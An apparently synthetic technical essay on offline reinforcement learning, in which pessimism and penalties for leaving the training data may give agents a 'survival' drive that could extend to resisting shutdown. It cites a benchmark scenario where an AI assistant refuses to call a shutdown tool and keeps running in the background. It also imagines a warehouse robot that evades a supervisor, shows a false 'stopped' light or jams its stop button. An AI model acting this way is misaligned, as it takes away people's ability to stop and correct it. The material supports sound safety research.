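# Staying Close to the Training Data and Self-Preservation in AI Agents

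## What it means to stay on-distribution, and what counts as self-preservation

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called the agent, by scoring what it does and adjusting it until it scores well. Many versions also lower the score when the agent leaves the situations its training data cover, because a learned system is unreliable where it has no data. Researchers disagree about whether this penalty could also make an agent resist shutdown. For many agents, the data include little or nothing about shutdown, so an agent trained to avoid the unfamiliar might act to keep itself running. But the same caution might also keep it from tampering with the off switch.

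Some warehouse robots carry shelves of goods between storage and packing stations. *DeepFleet* (2025), which describes models that learn how whole fleets of these robots move, puts the number at Amazon in the hundreds of thousands. Suppose engineers train one robot's controller on two years of logs from a single building. One morning a fallen rack blocks the usual aisle, and the only open route is a corridor that no robot in the logs ever entered. A supervisor stands at the entrance to the corridor with a hand near the robot's stop button. The logs include a few stops, but each of those recordings ends when somebody pressed the button, so they don't show what happened next. Engineers have good methods for deciding whether the robot should enter the corridor. Whether those methods also shape what it does about the button is a separate question, and asking it precisely requires some definitions.

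### States, rewards and the reach of the data

A *state*, s, is whatever about the situation bears on what happens next: the robot's position, its load, the traffic around it, whether its motors have power. An *action*, a, is something the agent can do there. A *policy*, π, gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. After each action the agent receives a *reward* r(s,a), perhaps one point for a delivered shelf, and moves to a new state. Later rewards count for less. A *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so that with γ = 0.99 a delivery a hundred steps away counts for about 0.37 of a delivery now. The quantity to maximize is the expected discounted return,

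J(π) = E[r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + …],

and the *value* of a state is the same sum counted from that state onward.

The robot in the example used offline reinforcement learning, meaning that it learned only from logs and had no chance to experiment. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain that this approach is appealing in clinical trials, online teaching and product recommendation because there is no good simulator of the people involved and experiments can harm them. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control* (2026) applies the approach to warehouses.

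Let μ be the distribution that the logged states and actions come from. Its *support* is the set of state-action pairs with positive probability under μ. Braking at a junction is in the support, but entering the corridor is not. A pair is either in the support or not, but it can be more or less *on-distribution*, depending on how closely it resembles the states and actions that the data cover. A pair that appears twice in two years of logs is in the support, but two examples are too few to learn much from.

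An algorithm that picks the action with the highest estimated value tends to pick actions whose values are overestimated. Its estimates for state-action pairs without data are close to guesses, and some are far too high. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes this overestimation as a well-known concern. An agent that can experiment corrects the error by trying the action. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that algorithms for such agents even raise the estimates for uncertain regions so that the agent will explore them. An offline agent can't collect more data, so it makes sense to lower those estimates instead.

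### Three penalties for leaving the data

*Pessimism* judges each policy by the worst return that the data leave open. If 𝓜 is the set of models of the world that fit the logs, and J_M(π) is the return of π in model M, the algorithm solves

max over π of [ min over M in 𝓜 of J_M(π) ].

Jiang and Xie take the minimum over value functions instead of whole models, but they introduce the idea with a one-step choice, where it is clearest. Suppose the logs contain ten thousand trips by the long way, which put its value between 9.8 and 10.2 points, and only two trips by a shortcut. Those two averaged 14 points, but the shortcut's true value could be anywhere from 3 to 25. The shortcut has the higher average, but a pessimistic robot takes the long way because it compares the lowest possible values, 9.8 and 3.

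The rule's guarantee takes one line to prove. Let a* be the option that is truly best, â the option chosen, R the true worth of an option and R⁻ the lower end of its interval. Then R(â) ≥ R⁻(â) ≥ R⁻(a*), so the loss from choosing â is at most R(a*) − R⁻(a*), the uncertainty about the best option alone. Large errors about the other options don't affect this bound, provided the intervals contain the true values. The drawback, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* points out, is that the policy avoids poorly covered regions even when their true value is high. Pessimism is a standard tool wherever engineers must learn from existing records, such as medical or commercial ones.

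An *uncertainty penalty* builds similar caution into the reward. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, first fit a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. They then let the agent practice inside that model with the reward

r(s,a) − λu(s,a),

where u(s,a) measures how uncertain the model is and λ sets the price. A policy's return inside the model differs from its true return only because the model sometimes predicts the wrong next state. Each mistake distorts the return by at most γc times the size of the prediction error, where c is a constant that depends on how large values can get. If u is never smaller than the actual error, and λ = γc, then the penalized return inside the model cannot exceed the true return. Maximizing it raises a floor under the agent's real performance, which makes the method a relative of pessimism. In practice nobody has a u that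 provably bounds the error everywhere, so Yu and colleagues substitute the variance that their learned model predicts.

Roboticists use this technique for robots trained in a learned simulator. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) reports results for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Setting λ to 1.0 worked. At 0.5 or below, the policy scored well in the simulator by exploiting the simulator's errors, and at 2.0 or above it kept to well-known states and became overly conservative.

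A *KL penalty* ties the agent to another policy, the base policy π₀, and to a dataset only indirectly. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π‖π₀) is the average, over actions drawn from π, of log π(a|s) − log π₀(a|s). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π favors actions that are rare under π₀. The agent maximizes

E[reward] − β KL(π‖π₀).

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this objective to control theory. The objective is best known for its use in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which fine-tunes language models on people's preferences. The base policy is usually the model before this fine-tuning, and the reward comes from a second model that predicts human judgments. The second model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), training without the penalty can collapse onto a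 narrow set of responses that exploit the second model's errors.

In *Lecture 10* of a course on language-model training, Lambert derives the best policy under this objective. That policy multiplies the base policy's probability for each response by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If a response has a 1 percent chance under the base policy and a reward 2 points above all the others, its probability rises to about 7 percent with β = 1 and about 97 percent with β = 0.25. A response with base probability zero stays at zero, but *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* assumes, as is common for language models, that the base model gives every string of text some positive probability. Under that assumption, the penalty discourages odd responses but doesn't rule any out.

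Lambert reports that the KL penalty is disappearing from the training of language-model agents that use tools. GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up learning, and Moonshot trains its Kimi models, from K2 to K3, without a reference policy. In such training, a KL penalty has no effect on how an agent behaves around its off switch.

### Unusual actions and unusual states

Driving forward is an ordinary action for a warehouse robot, but at the blocked junction it leads into the corridor. Mao and colleagues distinguish out-of-distribution actions from out-of-distribution states. An out-of-distribution action is one that the data-collecting policy never takes in a state that appears in the data, while an out-of-distribution state is one that doesn't appear in the data at all. Ordinary actions can lead to out-of-distribution states by chance, and so can outside disturbances, for which they give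 the examples of wind and human interference.

Penalizing a policy for taking different actions from the base policy can still let it reach very different states. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained policies to dose insulin for simulated diabetes patients, with a reward that put the cost of insulin ahead of the patients' health. A policy that tended to give slightly less insulin looked much like the base policy action by action, yet it took glucose levels far outside the healthy range. They compared a KL penalty on actions with a KL penalty on *occupancy*, the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state taking each action. The base policy scored −72.6 thousand on patient health, the true objective. The best policy with an action penalty scored −73.4 thousand, which was no improvement, while the best with an occupancy penalty scored −48.9 thousand.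 With no penalty, the score fell to −599 thousand.

The two penalties are equivalent when an episode is a single response, as in ordinary chat fine-tuning. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ once language-model agents train over many turns and tool calls.

This difference could determine whether a person manages to press a robot's stop button. If no robot in the logs ever blocked a person's hand, a penalty on unusual actions discourages blocking, whatever it would achieve. An agent that copies its base policy incurs no such penalty, even in a state nobody has seen before. A penalty on unusual states, however, may apply to being switched off if the logs lack that state. Ordinary driving that happens to take the robot out of the supervisor's reach would then incur a smaller penalty than being switched off.

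### One step ahead, or for good

Whether an agent stays on-distribution also depends on how far ahead it plans. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) uses a small grid world with a key to reach and lava to avoid. Every recorded run that touched the lava ended there. An agent that imitates the data one step at a time takes only actions that appear in the data, but some of those actions lead to the lava, where the recorded runs end.

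To stay within the data over the long term, an agent has to count future departures as well as present ones. Let c(s,a) be 1 for any state-action pair outside the support of the data and 0 for any pair inside it. The long-term requirement is that the expected discounted sum of c over the agent's future states and actions stays at or near zero. The agent then has a reason to avoid even a familiar state if every way out of it leads off the data. Li and colleagues argue that pessimism gives agents a long-range incentive of this kind, which they call a "survival instinct". A more neutral term is *on-distribution drive*, meaning an incentive, created by the training objective, to keep future states and actions like those in the data.

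Some methods also train an agent to return to the training distribution after leaving it. Mao and colleagues add random noise to recorded states and train the policy to move from the disturbed states back to familiar, high-value ones. Any operator would want a robot to recover this way after a gust of wind, but the same behavior works against a supervisor who has deliberately pushed the robot aside.

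### Staying upright, staying in the episode and resisting shutdown

Hopper is a standard simulated test in which a one-legged robot has to move forward as fast as it can without falling. A policy that keeps the robot upright protects it, in a sense, but this is *avoiding failure*, because balance is part of the task and nobody has asked the robot to stop.

*Avoiding terminal states* is a matter of arithmetic. A terminal state ends the episode, and Jiang and Xie model it as a state that leads only to itself and pays nothing, as when a patient completes a treatment or a user closes a chat. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), which presents an alternative to uncertainty penalties, writes out the update that methods with such penalties use:

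Q(s,a) ← r − λU(s,a) + γ(1 − d) max Q(s′,a′).

Here Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s, U is the uncertainty, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state s′, and d is 1 if the episode ends and 0 if it continues. When d is 1, all future rewards and penalties drop out. The calculation can therefore favor prolonging or ending an episode, even though it doesn't represent humans. If each further step would bring a net 0.1 points forever, then with γ = 0.99 continuing is worth 10 points and ending is worth 0, so the best policy keeps the episode going. If penalties outweigh rewards and each step nets −0.1, continuing is worth −10 and the best policy ends the episode.

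Safety researchers worry about agents resisting a person who wants to switch them off. *SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents, defines self-preservation as anything an agent does that blocks, postpones or undoes a decision to switch it off, replace it, limit it or retrain it, whatever the reason. In one scenario, a research assistant running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite finds out that stopping for a security update means permanent deletion. It says it will keep running in the background, and it never calls the shutdown tool. The definition excludes checking the facts before stopping, trying a legitimate smaller fix, and doing poor work across the whole task.

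The warehouse robot might back out of the supervisor's reach, make one more delivery before stopping, or show a "stopped" light while its motors run. It might also jam the button, which is *tampering*, interference with the mechanism people use to switch the agent off. All of these are *shutdown avoidance*, the part of self-preservation that concerns the off switch.

A robot can have excellent balance and still stop on command, and it can learn to prolong its episodes in a simulator that has no stop button. Evidence about balance or episode length therefore bears on the supervisor's case only if a human stop looks like a fall in the data, with the record ending and the reward ceasing. It is no safer to infer a cause from self-preserving behavior, because Zhang and colleagues define self-preservation by what the agent does and leave the cause open. For example, a robot that avoids unfamiliar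 corridors would be hard to switch off if all the building's stop buttons were in such corridors, even though nothing in its objective concerns shutdown.

The question is whether a drive to stay on-distribution gives an agent an incentive to resist being stopped, beyond any incentive its reward already provides. "Stay close to the data" is too vague to settle this. For the warehouse robot, the answer depends on whether the penalty applies to actions or states, how far ahead the robot plans, and the assumptions used in training about what happens just after someone presses stop.

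## The view that pessimism gives agents a drive to survive

Li and colleagues argue that the drive to stay on-distribution, which they trace to pessimism, can be strong enough to override the reward. Their main evidence is that pessimistic agents often do well even when trained on uninformative or misleading rewards. In one of their experiments, a simulated hopper loses about a point for every step it stays upright, yet it stays upright for almost the whole episode. Since the reward can't explain this behavior, the cause must lie in the data and in how the algorithm treats anything missing from the data.

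### A grid world with misleading rewards

The grid world with the key and the lava is small enough to work through by hand. It has 25 squares, and the agent can move forward, turn left or turn right. Reaching the key adds 1 point, touching lava subtracts 1 point and every other action subtracts 0.01. An episode lasts 20 steps, and an agent that reaches the key stays there. The agent can walk through lava, but every recording that includes touching lava ends at that moment.

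The data consist of 500 recorded episodes, of which 100 are copies of the best route to the key and 400 are copies of a route that runs into the lava. Behavior cloning takes the most common recorded action in each state, so it goes into the lava and scores −1.19. Pessimistic value iteration (PEVI) scores 0.92, the best possible result. It scored the same when Li and colleagues replaced the recorded rewards with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the negatives of the true rewards, so that the agent gained a point for entering the lava and lost one for reaching the key.

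PEVI, which *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* credits to Jin, Yang and Wang, works backward from the last step of the episode. For each action that appears n times in the data for a given state and step, it averages the recorded reward plus the value of the next state, then subtracts β/√n, where β sets the degree of pessimism. An action that never appears for that state and step gets a floor value below anything the agent could earn. PEVI then sets each state's value to that of its highest-valued action.

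Suppose that all rewards are zero. β can be zero too, because nothing in this world happens by chance. The floor is then −1. On the route to the key, every step has a recorded successor until the end of the episode, so that route is worth 0. On the other route, the recording stops in the lava. The data contain no action after that, so all three possible actions get the floor value and the lava is worth −1. This value passes back to the point where the routes divide, and the agent turns toward the key. It follows the only recordings that last the full episode, which happen to be the ones that reach the key, even though nothing in the data marks lava as bad.

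If the floor is low enough, a misleading reward can't reverse this choice. Over 20 steps with rewards between −1 and 1, every route earns between −20 and 20 points, so a penalty of more than 40 points for leaving the data outweighs any possible gain. The proof for episodes of fixed length uses the same reasoning, with a penalty of 2H + 1 for an episode of H steps, or 41 here.

### The constrained problem

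The central proposition generalizes this example. A sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves a problem that nobody wrote into its objective:

maximize V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ 0.

Here V_r(π) is the expected discounted return of policy π under the reward in the data, which may be wrong. As before, c marks the state-action pairs outside the support, so V_c(π) is the expected discounted number of steps the agent spends off the data.

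The proof starts with the reward r and a second reward, r − Λc, which subtracts a penalty Λ for every step outside the support. The two are identical wherever there are data, so no dataset can distinguish them, and a learner that prepares for the worst has to do well under both. The *regret* of a learned policy is the amount by which its return falls short of another policy's. Li and colleagues call a learner *admissible* if its regret against any well-covered policy is small under every reward that matches the recorded one on the data, whatever values that reward takes elsewhere between −R and 1. Pessimistic learners are admissible for the same reason that the warehouse robot could safely choose the long way round. A pessimistic estimate doesn't exceed the true value, and it is nearly exact for a policy that stays within well-covered data.

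A simplified version of the rest of the proof is short. Let π† be the best policy among those that never leave the data, and let π̂ be the learned policy. Because V_c(π†) = 0, small regret under r − Λc means that

V_r(π†) − V_r(π̂) + Λ V_c(π̂) ≤ ε,

where ε shrinks as the dataset grows. The term with Λ can't be negative, so π̂ earns at most ε less than π†. Since rewards lie between −1 and 1, the returns of any two policies differ by at most 2/(1 − γ), and therefore

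V_c(π̂) ≤ [2/(1 − γ) + ε] / Λ.

With γ = 0.99 and a small ε, the numerator is about 200. A learner pessimistic enough to allow for a penalty of 20,000 takes about 0.01 steps off the data in expectation. The published proof uses constrained optimization theory, and its bound also approaches zero as the pessimism and the dataset grow.

Li and colleagues extend the result to nine algorithms, including versions of MOPO, which subtracts an uncertainty penalty, and MOReL, which is described below. The conditions are demanding. MOPO's penalty has to be on the order of the largest possible return wherever there are no data, but a penalty computed from a model's predicted variance isn't guaranteed to be that large. More pessimism also requires more data. In the bound for MOReL, the error grows in proportion to R and shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of recorded transitions, so halving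 it takes 16 times as much data. The proofs for particular algorithms cover finite sets of states and actions, and the theory doesn't account for the difficulty of finding a policy that stays within the data. It also assumes that such a policy exists, so the guarantee doesn't apply if every route through the data eventually leads off it.

### Unknown territory as an ending

In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) explicitly connect the unfamiliar with an ending. They fit a model of the world and sort state-action pairs into known and unknown, depending on whether they can guarantee that the model is accurate there. The agent then plans in a modified model in which every unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT. The agent can't leave HALT and loses κ points for each step it spends there. With κ = 1 and γ = 0.99, HALT has a value of −100. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*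 (2025) calls this the canonical method for penalizing a learned model's predictions outside the dataset.

HALT exists only in the model the agent plans with. The corridor that no warehouse robot ever entered may be safe, but a robot trained with MOReL plans as though entering it would stop the robot for good and bring a large penalty.

The modified model is useful because a policy's return in it never exceeds the policy's real return, apart from errors about the starting state and the known region. But it can undervalue a policy that would leave the known region, by up to 2R_max/(1 − γ) times the expected value of γ^T, where R_max is the largest possible reward and T is the time of the first departure. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, a departure after 100 steps can lower the estimate by up to 73 points, and one after 500 steps by up to 1.3. An agent trained this way therefore has a much stronger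 incentive to avoid leaving the known region soon than to avoid leaving it much later.

The size of the penalty is a design choice. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also replaces unreliable predictions with a move to a state the agent can't leave, but the reward there is zero, so whether the agent avoids that state depends on the rewards available elsewhere.

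The grid world is the more informative example for questions about shutdown, because there PEVI treats an ending, the break in the recording at the lava, as unknown territory and gives it the lowest value available. MOReL instead treats unknown territory as an ending.

### When staying within the data is enough

Staying within the data makes an agent good at its task only if the data are biased in a helpful way, which Li and colleagues call *positive data bias*. Data have this bias, for a given set of rewards, if every policy that nearly solves the constrained problem under any of those rewards also does well under the true reward. If such policies fall short of the best one by at most ε, the bias is 1/ε, or infinite if ε is zero. Recordings of an optimal policy have infinite bias, because an agent can stay within them only by doing what that policy does.

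*Length bias* is a form of positive data bias in which longer recordings contain better behavior. It doesn't require an expert, and it arises naturally when people cut bad runs short. *Survival Instinct in Offline RL*, a web page that accompanies the paper, notes that engineers often reset a robot that is making no progress, because they have limited time to collect data. They also step in before a robot does something dangerous. Stopping a recording whenever the reward falls well below its maximum is enough to produce length bias, and so is excluding from the data any action after which even the best policy would do badly.

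In this theory, human intervention is therefore a source of good data. If a supervisor stops the robot before each collision, the long runs in the logs are the safe ones. From those logs, a pessimistic learner can work out how to drive safely, even though no collisions were recorded. But it does so by treating the moments when the supervisor stepped in as points where the data end, and avoiding them.

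The theory predicts that a pessimistic learner needs only one of a correct reward or positively biased data. An agent trained on data with only safe states should also rarely reach an unsafe one, whatever its reward, as long as some safe policy stays within the data.

### Hopper and walker2d

To test these predictions, Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents, including about 6,600 used only to choose settings. They used five algorithms. ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic. IQL and CQL are popular in practice, and IQL has no explicit pessimism. Decision Transformer, which predicts actions from recorded sequences and a target return, has no pessimism at all.

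Many of the experiments used D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. On its scale, a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. In hopper and in walker2d, a similar task with two legs, an episode ends when the robot falls or after 1,000 steps. In halfcheetah, every episode lasts 1,000 steps. The "medium" datasets come from a policy of middling skill, and the "medium-replay" datasets come from many different policies. The table gives ATAC's scores, each followed by the average episode length in steps.

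| Dataset | Data-collecting policy | Behavior cloning | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-random | 1.2 / 22.1 | 3.6 / 93.2 | 5.6 / 79.3 | 22.6 / 714.2 | 18.4 / 552.7 | 30.5 / 958.8 |
| hopper-medium | 44.3 / 457.2 | 53.3 / 540.5 | 84.8 / 808.4 | 94.0 / 999.7 | 92.3 / 998.9 | 91.5 / 997.6 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 15.0 / 197.0 | 26.7 / 345.4 | 101.5 / 1,000 | 65.7 / 904.5 | 77.2 / 909.4 | 48.1 / 909.6 |
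| walker2d-medium | 62.0 / 839.6 | 68.1 / 895.3 | 86.8 / 976.9 | 76.6 / 999.7 | 76.8 / 997.8 | 72.7 / 999.8 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 14.8 / 276.3 | 19.3 / 312.7 | 85.7 / 923.1 | 67.2 / 967.8 | 66.5 / 968.4 | 42.3 / 817.4 |

On hopper-medium, all three wrong rewards led to higher scores than the true reward and kept the hopper upright for nearly all of the 1,000 steps. Imitation can't explain episodes that long, because the policy that collected the data lasted only 457 steps on average and behavior cloning only 541. On walker2d-medium, the wrong rewards produced slightly longer episodes than the true reward but scores 10 to 14 points lower.

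The gap between survival and performance was larger on hopper-medium-replay. With the negated reward, PSPI kept the hopper up for all 1,000 steps but scored only 31.0. With the true reward, it also lasted all 1,000 steps but scored 101.4. The true reward is given for speed as well as for staying up, so the hopper trained with the negated reward must have moved forward much more slowly, staying within the data without doing much of its task.

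The true reward influenced the results, even though these agents never trained on it. For each dataset and each reward, Li and colleagues tried several degrees of pessimism, usually four, and kept whichever did best on the true reward. The settings they kept fit the theory. On hopper-medium, for example, ATAC did best with far more pessimism for the negated reward than for zero or random rewards. But an engineer with only a wrong reward couldn't tune the agents this way and might get worse results.

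### Robot arms and safety tests

Meta-World is a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer. For each of 15 tasks, Li and colleagues recorded 10 runs of a scripted policy and 100 runs of the same policy with added noise. The random and negated rewards are never below zero in these tasks, so failed attempts, which continue until the 500-step limit, usually earn more than successes. ATAC still inserted a peg in 83 percent of tests when trained on random rewards and 92 percent when trained on negated ones. It succeeded in 82 percent with the true reward, and behavior cloning succeeded in 58 percent. On a bin-picking task, ATAC succeeded only 41 percent of the time even with the true reward, while behavior cloning succeeded 72 percent of the time.

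The positive bias in these data came from a change to the benchmark. The researchers ended each successful episode early and marked its last state as terminal. A learner treats a terminal state as lasting forever, so success counts as staying within the data indefinitely, even though the episode is over. In the original benchmark, successes and failures both run for 500 steps, and the data generally have no such bias. A drive to stay on-distribution can therefore lead an agent to end an episode as well as to avoid ending it.

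To test the prediction about safety, the researchers took 16 datasets from an offline safety benchmark and removed every step that incurred a safety cost. ATAC, trained on the remaining steps, stayed within the cost limit on nine of the 16 tasks. The best specialized method for each task did so on seven. But on four tasks that involve driving in circles, ATAC's cost was 2.8 to 6 times the limit. The researchers suspect that a safe policy is hard to learn from those data, a kind of difficulty their theory leaves out.

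### Where wrong rewards failed

Halfcheetah recordings all have the same length, so their length doesn't indicate their quality. On halfcheetah-medium, ATAC scored 51.2 with the true reward and between 41.4 and 43.1 with the wrong ones, about the same as behavior cloning's 42.2. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, which mixes middling runs with expert ones, its score fell from 91.5 with the true reward to between 41.0 and 46.4 with the wrong ones, well below behavior cloning's 67.9. An agent can stay within these data by copying either kind of run, and a wrong reward doesn't train it to copy the better one.

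The medium-replay datasets show the same problem in robots that can fall. With wrong rewards, ATAC still kept the hopper up for more than 900 steps on average, but it scored between 48.1 and 77.2, compared with 101.5 with the true reward. The policies in the data stay up in many different ways, and the agent needs a good reward to choose well among them. Li and colleagues conclude that a more diverse dataset can hurt when the reward is poor, contrary to the usual advice to collect data as broadly as possible.

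They also propose a measure of positive data bias, which divides the best achievable return by the gap between that return and the worst result under the three wrong rewards. With 100 as the best achievable score, ATAC's results give about 12 for hopper-medium and 1.7 for halfcheetah-medium-expert.

CQL did worst on walker2d. On the medium dataset, its score fell from 81.4 with the true reward to 2.0 with zero rewards, 1.2 with random ones and 14.5 with negated ones. Its average episode with zero rewards lasted 105 steps, down from 991. The results on medium-replay and medium-expert were similar, but on the expert dataset CQL scored about 108 with every reward. The failures may mean that CQL is too weakly pessimistic to create a drive to survive, but they have another possible cause.

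### The missing falls

Before training on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues deleted the last transition of each hopper and walker2d run that ended in a fall. The original data mark a fall as terminal, so a fallen robot would stay within the data permanently, and an agent could satisfy the constraint by falling over. With those transitions removed, falling takes the agent outside the data. The hopper's drive to stay upright therefore depended on this edit. Whether being switched off counts as leaving the data likewise depends on how the logs record it.

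The comparison in the table changes both the reward and the data, since the main runs with the true reward kept the falls. To separate the two effects, the researchers also trained agents on the true reward with the falls deleted. They report that ATAC and PSPI did about as well either way, and most of the numbers are consistent with this. On hopper-medium, deleting the falls raised ATAC's score from 84.8 to 88.1 and its average episode length from 808 to 840 steps, still below what it achieved with zero rewards.

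Hopper-random is an exception, because the deletion alone lengthened ATAC's average episode from 79 to 567 steps and PSPI's from 99 to 517. Much of the apparent effect of wrong rewards on that dataset comes from the edited data.

The deletion often sharply lowered the scores of CQL and IQL. CQL's score on walker2d-medium with the true reward dropped from 81.4 to 2.1, about as low as with zero rewards, so its failure there is poor evidence about the effect of wrong rewards. Li and colleagues suggest that CQL and IQL became less stable without terminal signals. They report no runs that combine wrong rewards with the original falls. Such runs would have directly tested whether the drive to stay upright disappears when falling counts as part of the data.

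### Later tests and alternatives

Other researchers, who develop methods that learn a reward from people's preferences, now use wrong rewards to screen datasets. A dataset on which any reward works can't be used to test whether a method has learned the right one. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests each dataset with the same three wrong rewards. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Meta-World datasets on which agents can't learn with random or constant rewards. The effect thus appears on Meta-World tasks with some datasets but not others, as one would expect if it comes from the data rather than the tasks.

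Research on job scheduling supports the claim that learning from diverse data requires a good reward. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) finds that an offline learner can do better with data from random schedules than with data from sensible rules, because the random schedules include the results of many more choices. This advantage shrank or reversed when the reward did not match the objective or when the recordings were not all equally long.

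Agents can tolerate wrong rewards without being pessimistic. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) studies language models that improve at a task by reading their earlier attempts and the attached rewards in the prompt. Flipping the rewards did little harm on any of three benchmarks, and leaving them out made almost no difference. The paper's explanation is that the models mostly imitate the earlier attempts. Decision Transformer behaved similarly in the earlier experiments, scoring between 62.4 and 63.5 on hopper-medium with each of the four rewards. The evidence that pessimism creates a drive to survive is therefore strongest where an agent with a wrong reward clearly beats imitation, as ATAC did on hopper-medium.

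The amount of pessimism may also matter less than the proof suggests. According to *Generalization in offline RL* (2026), a mildly pessimistic learner can generalize worse than an extremely pessimistic one if its value estimates don't respect the symmetries of the task. The situations an agent avoids then depend on where its data has gaps, and increasing the penalty doesn't change that.

Some offline methods don't use pessimism. The agents in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* maximize their average return over all the models that fit the data, whereas a pessimistic agent would prepare for the worst of those models. They value an unfamiliar state at the average of the models' predictions, which may be high. The proof that pessimistic learners stay within their data doesn't apply to these agents.

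### What "survival" refers to

In this theory, an agent survives as long as it stays within its training data. The grid-world agent survives by going to the key and staying there, and the robot arm survives by finishing its task. The hopper survives by not falling, which in D4RL means keeping its height, tilt and joint speeds within fixed limits. No agent in the experiments could evade, delay or accept a human decision to stop it, so the results contain no direct evidence of shutdown avoidance.

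The argument for extending the theory to shutdown is that a stopped robot's log can closely resemble the recordings that end in lava. Suppose a warehouse robot's logs break off whenever a supervisor presses stop, and most of these stops happen at one junction. If the training algorithm gives the missing continuation a very low value, the robot has an incentive to take another familiar route, for the same reason that PEVI avoids the lava. The robot can have this incentive without any representation of the supervisor or of being switched off.

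Rewarding the robot for stopping might not help if it is pessimistic enough. The hopper stayed upright even though it lost points for every upright step. Li and colleagues similarly warn that social prejudices in data are hard to correct by relabeling the data with a different reward. If they are right, engineers who want a pessimistic robot to accept being stopped would need to change what happens after a stop in the logged data.

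## The view that minimizing surprise amounts to staying alive

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free energy principle* is a more general theory of why familiar states and survival go together. It holds that a living thing persists by keeping itself in the states it expects. In *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012), a debate written as a conversation, Friston sums up the principle as "avoid surprises and you will last longer." If the principle also holds for artificial agents, any agent that favors familiar states has some drive to survive, whatever its task.

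### Surprise as a number

The *surprise* of a state s is −log p(s), where p(s) is the probability the agent's model assigns to s. Suppose an animal's model assigns normal body temperature a probability of 0.98, a mild fever 0.019 and a severe chill 0.001. With natural logarithms, the surprises are 0.02, 3.96 and 6.91. If the animal's temperature follows these probabilities, its surprise averages 0.10. If it spends half its time severely chilled and half at normal temperature, the average is 3.46.

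When the model's probabilities match how often each state occurs, average surprise equals the *entropy* of the states, which is low when the same few states keep recurring. Free energy is an upper bound on surprise, so an animal that keeps its free energy low also keeps its surprise low. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) presents low surprise as a condition of survival, because an animal has to keep variables such as temperature and hydration within narrow limits, and leaving those limits is surprising.

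### An agent rewarded for familiar states

*SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) turned the idea into a reinforcement learning method that needs no task reward. The agent begins each episode with an empty record of the states it has visited. After each action, its reward is log p(s), the negative of the new state's surprise under a density model fitted to the record so far. The algorithm then adds the new state to the record and refits the model.

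In Tetris, where the player has to clear rows of falling blocks before they fill the board, the density model is a list of how often each square has been full. If a square was full in 5 of the last 100 boards, finding it empty adds ln 0.95, or −0.05, to the reward, and finding it full adds ln 0.05, or −3.00. A square that is full half the time lowers the reward by 0.69 either way. The agent therefore gets the most reward when the board hardly changes from step to step, which takes skill because new pieces keep falling.

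The agent has to see the density model's parameters as well as the board. The same board can be familiar in one episode and strange in another, so an agent that saw only the board would receive different rewards without seeing why. Adding the parameters and the step count to the state makes the reward a fixed function of what the agent sees, so standard algorithms can maximize it.

Seeing the parameters also lets the agent plan how its own expectations will change. Berseth and colleagues give the example of a robot that builds a shelter, which is unfamiliar at first but more predictable than the weather outside. They tested this in a maze with pursuing enemies and a safe room. With a bonus for exploration, the agent accepted more surprise while it searched for the door and experienced much less later.

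"Familiar" normally means familiar within the current episode, whereas offline methods compare states with a fixed dataset. But the density model can also start with recorded data. When Berseth and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot to walk, they loaded the model with eight recorded walks of 256 steps each, and the robot learned faster and fell less. The reward then works much like a penalty on unusual states. The researchers suggest that minimizing surprise might also discourage odd behavior that a reward's designer did not intend.

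### Tetris, Doom and a humanoid on a cliff

Berseth and colleagues chose environments that become disordered unless the agent intervenes. They compared SMiRL with agents rewarded for seeking novelty and with agents trained on the task itself.

The Tetris board was 4 by 10 squares, and each piece had three squares. After 3,000 rounds of training, SMiRL played almost perfectly and never lost, matching an agent trained directly to avoid losing. The estimated entropy of its boards was 5.2, compared with 17.1 for random play and 18.6 for an agent that sought novelty by building more and more varied piles of blocks.

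In two scenarios based on the shooter game Doom, monsters throw fireballs at the agent, and SMiRL learned to dodge them. In other tests, a two-dimensional humanoid had to stay up while sliding toward a cliff, standing on a treadmill that carried it backward, or balancing on a pedestal as boxes hit it. SMiRL reduced falls in all three tasks. It learned to brace itself at the cliff's edge, while the novelty-seeking agents jumped off both the cliff and the pedestal.

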